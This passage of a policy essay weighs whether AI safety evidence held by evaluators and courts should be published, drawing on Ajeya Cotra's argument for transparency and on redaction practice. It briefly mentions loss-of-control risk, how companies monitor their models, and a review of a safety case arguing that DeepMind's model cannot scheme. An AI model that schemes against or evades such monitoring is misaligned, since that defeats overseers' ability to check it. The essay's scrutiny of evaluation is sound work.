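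Evaluators also have political enemies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, noted that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. A developer unhappy with an evaluator's ruling would certainly cite such ties, even though they do not make the evaluator's findings wrong. Evaluators are therefore better suited to advising a judge as experts than to deciding disputes themselves. The court can force the company to produce a passage, and the evaluator can explain what it means.

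### Ajeya Cotra's argument for public evidence

All of these arrangements require the public to trust somebody who has read the secret material. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is the wrong goal for a field with so little settled science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to talk about outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and evaluators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on difficult questions.

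She expects publication to help in three ways. Companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and they would make different trade-offs because they gain less from rapid progress but would still suffer from a catastrophe. And everyone could judge whether an evaluator had been rigorous or had gone easy on the company, which nobody can do when only the conclusion is published.

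A judge's private ruling has none of these advantages. "I have read the passage and it is dangerous" is the kind of opaque judgment Cotra objects to, and the judge knows less about AI than METR does. Her argument also shows a flaw in the invented example. The regulator gets nearly the whole file, but outside scientists still cannot tell whether the threshold judgment was right.

But Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Evidence about how a company monitors its models would seldom help a terrorist grow a virus, so the main obstacle to publishing it is commercial. Biology is different because the dangerous details are often the evidence. The details in eight unpublished troubleshooting assignments would help outside scientists assess the test, but they would also help an attacker. Even when the risk is loss of control, publishing how a company gets more research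 out of its models could speed up its rivals, as Anthropic said it feared METR's report would. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. She writes that METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included a methods appendix but not the prompts or code.

A court can act on part of her argument by withholding less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers describe what they have removed, because a document with clearly described redactions is more useful than one that relies on private evidence without acknowledgment. The judge could publish the index with only the dangerous descriptions removed, and name the experts who advised on each passage. Each withholding order could also expire after two years unless the developer proved its claim again. Biological techniques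 and ways around a model's safeguards often become public or obsolete by then, and once the passage was published, other scientists could check whether the judge had been right, which the families of the men who died at Waycross had to wait about fifty years to do.
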